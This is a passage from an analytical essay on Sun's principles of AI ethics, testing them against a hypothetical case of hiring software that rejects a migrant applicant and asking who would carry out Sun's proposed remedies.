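Sun starts from the difference between what AI can do and what it should do. That something is technically possible is no reason to do it, and Sun cites the psychologist Erich Fromm's criticism of the rule that people should try whatever technology allows. Research that could seriously endanger people, or whose results nobody can predict, should go to public discussion and a democratic decision before it starts. Sun then draws on both deontology, the view that some duties hold whatever the results, and consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. The list opens with these four principles:

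1. **People-oriented principle.** Science and technology create value, so they must serve human needs and human survival. Machines must obey human commands, must never intentionally harm people and must not stand by when people are in danger. They must also put up with human defects.
2. **Principle of impartiality.** People expect to get what they deserve without discrimination, and it is rational for them to recognise one another's interests. Everyone should therefore have a fair chance to use AI and share its benefits. Sun adds welfare, help for poorer countries and regions, and limits on both "capital logic" and "technical logic".
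3. **Transparency principle.** AI research goes on in a black box and could lead to catastrophe. Regulators, an ethics commission and the public should supervise it, and superintelligence must stay explainable and predictable. Designers and users must report destructive results at once.
4. **Principle of informed consent.** AI can change people's minds and lives, and its use of data affects their dignity and rights. Those who collect or use the data must ask first. If unforeseen harm to someone's life, mental integrity or rights appears, they must stop and ask again.

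The second principle addresses who owns the intelligent system, which Sun's 2022 abstract doesn't mention. In 2018 Sun regarded capital as a force that needs restraint, and this position is closer to that of critics such as Wang and Yuan.

The third principle would be very hard to apply to the machines that worry Sun most. Yang suggests that people may have no choice but to trust a superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God. If Yang is right about such a machine, Sun's principle amounts to a ban on building it, and perhaps Sun should say so.

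The demand that robots always obey also fits poorly with Sun's later work. According to the 2024 abstract, robots may claim rights and should take on the corresponding duties. A being with rights can refuse some commands, so if robots earned rights, Sun would have to drop the demand or explain what purpose those rights would serve.

### A rejected job application

Suppose Lin, the invented call-centre clerk, applies for a sales job and the employer's software rejects the application. Under the people-oriented principle, a manager must be able to overrule the software. Impartiality requires that the software not mark Lin down for being a migrant. Transparency requires that an outside examiner be able to find out whether it did. Informed consent means the employer must ask before using Lin's old call-centre scores. Lin can refuse, but if every employer asks for the scores, Lin won't get a job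 without agreeing.

Impartiality and informed consent can conflict here. Suppose the software shortlists 40 of 100 local applicants and 20 of 100 migrants. An examiner who sees all 200 records will notice the gap. Now suppose that 50 of the 80 rejected migrants, who distrust the company, refuse to let anyone use their data. The examiner then sees only 50 migrants, of whom the software shortlisted 20. That is 40%, the same rate as for the locals, so the figures no longer show the discrimination.

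The examiner could use the records without consent, which breaks one principle, or respect the refusals and miss a breach of the other. Sun's wording does not settle which principle should take priority, whereas Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which Sun quotes as a forerunner, are ranked. A sensible compromise would let an independent examiner see the records only for this purpose and forbid the employer to see them, but that would still be an exception to consent.

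Chinese rules now address some of these issues. Xinmin (2025), in *人工智能时代的科技伦理*, describes measures on AI ethics that make universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies engaged in AI work responsible for their own ethics management. Those that are able should set up an ethics committee. Reviews focus on fairness, control and reliability, transparency, traceable responsibility and staff qualifications. Consent is not one of these five headings, although reviewers could consider it under another. Traceable responsibility would help Lin, since logs are supposed to show which step failed and who is responsible. But an employer that only buys the software may not count as engaged in AI work, in which case only the developer would have to review it.

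Sun's idea that robots should bear their own responsibilities would make Lin's position worse. Penalties would not deter the software, and it has no money, so a company would have to pay any compensation. If the employer could blame the software, Lin would have to prove more to get the same payment.

### Who would carry out the remedies?

In the 2022 abstract, Sun calls for building an ideal society, for human beings themselves to evolve, and for an "ecological system" in which humans and intelligent machines evolve and grow together. The grammatical subject throughout is "we". According to Chongqing University, Sun called in the 2024 lecture for recognising the value and rights of labour and reforming education.

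In the 2018 chapter, the main good of the ideal society is free time, which people could spend on science, art, sport or anything else that develops their abilities. Sun accepts that capital remains greedy in the intelligent age and that some people still take the product of others' labour, but expects productivity to rise so much that free time will increase for everyone and the exploiters' monopoly on it will weaken. This is the most doubtful step in the plan, because an employer who needs half as many hours can dismiss half the staff. Only a government could shorten working hours for everyone, through limits on working time, taxes and the welfare system that Sun asks for under impartiality. Support for poorer countries would also need agreements between governments.

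"The evolution of man himself" could mean education and culture. It probably includes biology too, because in 2018 Sun described human-machine integration as a way for people to improve their memory, reasoning and other abilities. Biotechnology companies and hospitals would supply the improvements, and without public funding only the rich could buy them, which would breach the principle of impartiality. Integration would also further blur the boundary between humans and machines, and that blurring was part of Sun's complaint. Sun can answer the second objection by saying that people should protect their position as agents more than an unaltered body. For example, an implant that restores lost speech makes someone more of an agent.

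AI developers would be responsible for co-evolution, along with regulators who could slow them down. Sun compares the gap between people and future AI to a running race against an aeroplane. People and AI can hardly develop together if AI improves every few months and people change over many generations. So either people must change themselves quickly, with the difficulties just described, or somebody must limit the pace of AI development. Yang proposes an "intelligent contract", under which humans and superintelligence would each help the other to develop. However, the contract would need to be enforceable, and humans would be the weaker party.

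Legislators, courts and trade unions are more familiar with labour rights, and can require an employer to explain a dismissal or pay for retraining. It is harder to say who owes anything to people no employer wants. Sun recognises this problem and quotes the sociologist Manuel Castells, who thought workers might one day miss being exploited because exploitation is at least a relationship. If labour is a "sacred right", as Sun writes in the chapter, only the state could plausibly honour it for these people, by offering public jobs.

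Of Sun's proposals, education reform is the one where it is clearest who would act: ministries, universities and schools. Sun wants it to change people's thinking and to form "new era individuals" who are attuned to historical trends and can work alongside machines. But Sun concedes in the 2018 chapter that constant relearning puts workers under great mental stress. The aim is also questionable, because teaching pupils to fit the trend adapts people to machines, whereas the people-oriented principle requires machines to be adapted to people. Pupils would also need to learn when to reject a machine's advice and how to explain why.
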